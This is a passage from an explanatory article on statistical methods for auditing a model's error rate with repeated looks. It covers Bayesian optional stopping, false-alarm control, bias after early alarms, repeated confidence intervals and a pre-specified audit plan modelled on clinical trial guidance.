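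Posterior odds can remain calibrated under optional stopping, where the results so far determine when an experiment ends. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeats a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, which drew 20,000 data sets under each of two hypotheses. Rouder's version with optional stopping continued each experiment until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the sample size reached 25. Results with posterior odds of, say, 3.5 to 1 still came from the favoured hypothesis about 3.5 times as often as from the other. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) extends this result to more general cases, provided that the prior doesn't depend on when the experiment stops.

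In the running example, an auditor could stop and raise an alarm when the probability of failure reaches 95%. If one model in ten fails, as the prior assumes, at least 95% of these alarms will be correct. But if only one in 100 fails, only about two-thirds will be. A wrong prior also misleads an auditor who looks once, but in de Heide and Grünwald's simulations, optional stopping made the conclusions more sensitive to the prior.

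De Heide and Grünwald are mainly concerned with default priors, which people choose for convenience. Jeffreys' prior, a common default for a proportion, makes a value within one percentage point of 0% or 100% about ten times as likely as a value within one point of 50%. When De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who used this prior whether they would accept a bet based on it, most said no. The standard method of deriving Jeffreys' prior also gives different priors for different stopping rules, so an auditor who uses it can't ignore the repeated looks altogether.

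Frequentists reply that the chance of a false alarm still depends on the number of looks. In the simulated trial by Sokolova and Sokolov, a rule that stopped when the treatment had a 97.5% probability of being better gave a false positive 13.5% of the time with 20 looks. Reducing that rate to 2.5% required raising the threshold to about 99.8%, which left the rule with 69% power, slightly less than the e-process.

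The 13.5% is the share of ineffective treatments that the rule approves, while the Bayesian calculation concerns the share of approvals that are wrong. An organisation that has promised suppliers a maximum false-alarm rate needs the first rate. One deciding which of its many models to investigate may find the second more useful, if it has enough past audits to estimate how often models fail.

For a simple choice between 5% and 7%, an auditor can use a Bayes factor and still control false alarms across repeated looks, because the Bayes factor is an e-process. De Heide and Grünwald point out that this holds whenever the null hypothesis specifies a single distribution, but not for Bayes factors in general.

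Regulators have not settled the matter either. The FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) allows success criteria based on the type I error rate, on posterior probability or on the costs of each decision, according to Sokolova and Sokolov. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, describes its section on Bayesian methods as "not fully harmonized".

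### Why an early alarm exaggerates the failure

Whichever method raises the alarm, the error rate observed at that point can overstate the model's true rate. Under Pocock's rule with exact limits, a January alarm requires at least 12 errors in 100 outputs, so the observed rate is always at least 12%. A model with a true error rate of 7% reaches that threshold about 5% of the time, and when it does, its observed rate averages 12.8%.

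The exaggeration shrinks as the sample grows. With O'Brien–Fleming limits of 17 errors above expectation, the audit raises an alarm only if the observed error rate is at least 10.7% in March, 7.8% in June or 6.4% in December.

Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*, distinguish two kinds of bias. *Conditional bias* is the average error among trials that stopped at a particular look, and it can be large after an early stop. *Unconditional bias* is the average error across all trials, including those that continued, and it is usually small. They cite Freidlin and Korn, who found that stopping a well-designed trial early has a negligible effect on estimates if the trial has at least half its planned information.

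Freidlin and Korn also found that successful trials with a single analysis overestimate the effect in much the same way. If the running example had only its December look, a model with a true rate of 6% would have an average observed rate of 6.7% in the years when it set off the alarm.

Few trials correct for this bias. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) cites a review in which 46 group-sequential trials had stopped early and only three reported a bias correction. Part of the reason may be that no single correction is clearly best, as a January alarm with exactly 12 errors illustrates:

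- A *median-unbiased* estimate is equally likely to be above or below the true rate over the whole plan. It treats an earlier alarm as more extreme than a later one, and finds the rate at which a result at least as extreme as the observed one has a 50% chance. After 12 errors in January that is about 11.7%, so it hardly changes the raw figure.
- A *conditional* correction looks for the true rate at which January alarms would show 12 errors on average. But every January alarm has at least 12 errors, so the average is above 12 at any realistic rate and the estimate falls to zero. With 13 errors, it jumps to about 8%.

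The second result is absurd. Asikanius and colleagues report a similar problem in trials, where a conditional correction can suggest that a treatment doesn't help even though the trial stopped because its results showed a benefit. They don't consider conditional corrections a good default. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Exact sequential single-arm trial design with curtailment for binary endpoint* (2023) describes another option, which is to estimate the bias that the stopping plan causes and subtract it from the raw proportion.

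A *repeated confidence interval* allows for the planned looks by replacing the usual 1.96 in an ordinary 95% interval with the boundary for each look. Suppose the audit finds 50 errors in 500 outputs by the end of May. The observed rate is 10% and the standard error is 1.34 points, so the ordinary interval runs from 7.4% to 12.6%. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary for May is 3.25, which widens the interval to 5.6% to 14.4%. There is a 95% chance that all of the year's repeated intervals contain the true rate, even if the organisation continues the audits after an alarm.

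The simplest remedy is to draw a new sample. If the organisation labels another 300 outputs after an alarm, the error rate in that sample is not biased by the stopping rule, because those outputs played no part in triggering the alarm. A model with a 7% error rate would average 21 errors in the new sample, which makes it easier to see that the original 12% was too high. The audit report should give both estimates. Similarly, data in clinical trials can continue to arrive after the decision to stop. Under the FDA's E20 draft, sponsors should report both the interim analysis and the analysis of all available data.

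### What the plan should fix in advance

Many of the problems above arise when someone makes a choice after seeing the results. The E20 draft asks for the number and timing of looks, the decision rules and the statistical methods before a trial begins. A plan for the running example could be as short as this:

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The error rate is at most 5% |
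| Error rates of the test | Alpha of 2.5%; about 81% power to detect a rate of 7% |
| Maximum sample | 1,200 outputs, 100 drawn at random each month |
| Labels | Who supplies them, how long the auditor waits, and how corrections enter the count |
| Looks | At the end of each month; extra looks only for reasons unrelated to the results |
| Spending function and limits | O'Brien–Fleming type; alarm at 17 errors above expectation |
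| Access to results | The auditor and a review committee |
| Response to an alarm | Investigation within a week, 300 new labels, then repair, restriction or withdrawal |
| Reported estimate | Raw rate, repeated confidence interval and rate in the new sample |

If the auditor estimates the false-alarm rate by simulation, the plan should include the code, the random seed and the number of runs. The E20 draft suggests that 100,000 or more runs may be needed to estimate a type I error rate. With a true rate of 2.5%, the standard error would be about 0.5 percentage points with 1,000 runs and about 0.05 points with 100,000.

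The rule on access addresses Pocock's worry, also raised in the FDA's guidance on monitoring committees, that interim results change how people behave. In an audit, a reviewer who knows that the model is one error short of the limit may judge a borderline answer differently. Trial committees often receive a report with an open part, which covers matters such as recruitment and missing data, and a closed part, which contains the comparative results. An auditor could likewise tell the reviewers and the supplier how many labels are overdue but not how many errors there are.

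The plan should also state how much discretion the committee has. According to the FDA's guidance, a trial committee may continue a trial after the results cross a boundary for benefit, but stopping for benefit before they cross it breaks the type I error guarantee. An audit committee could investigate a model at any time, but if it declared a formal failure below the limit, it could no longer claim a 2.5% false-alarm rate.

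Trial committees can also recommend steps short of stopping a trial, such as excluding patients at higher risk or adding a screening test. The equivalents for a model include switching it off for one type of scan or having a person check its answers. Agreeing on these steps in advance lets the organisation estimate the consequences of a false alarm, which it needs to know before choosing alpha.
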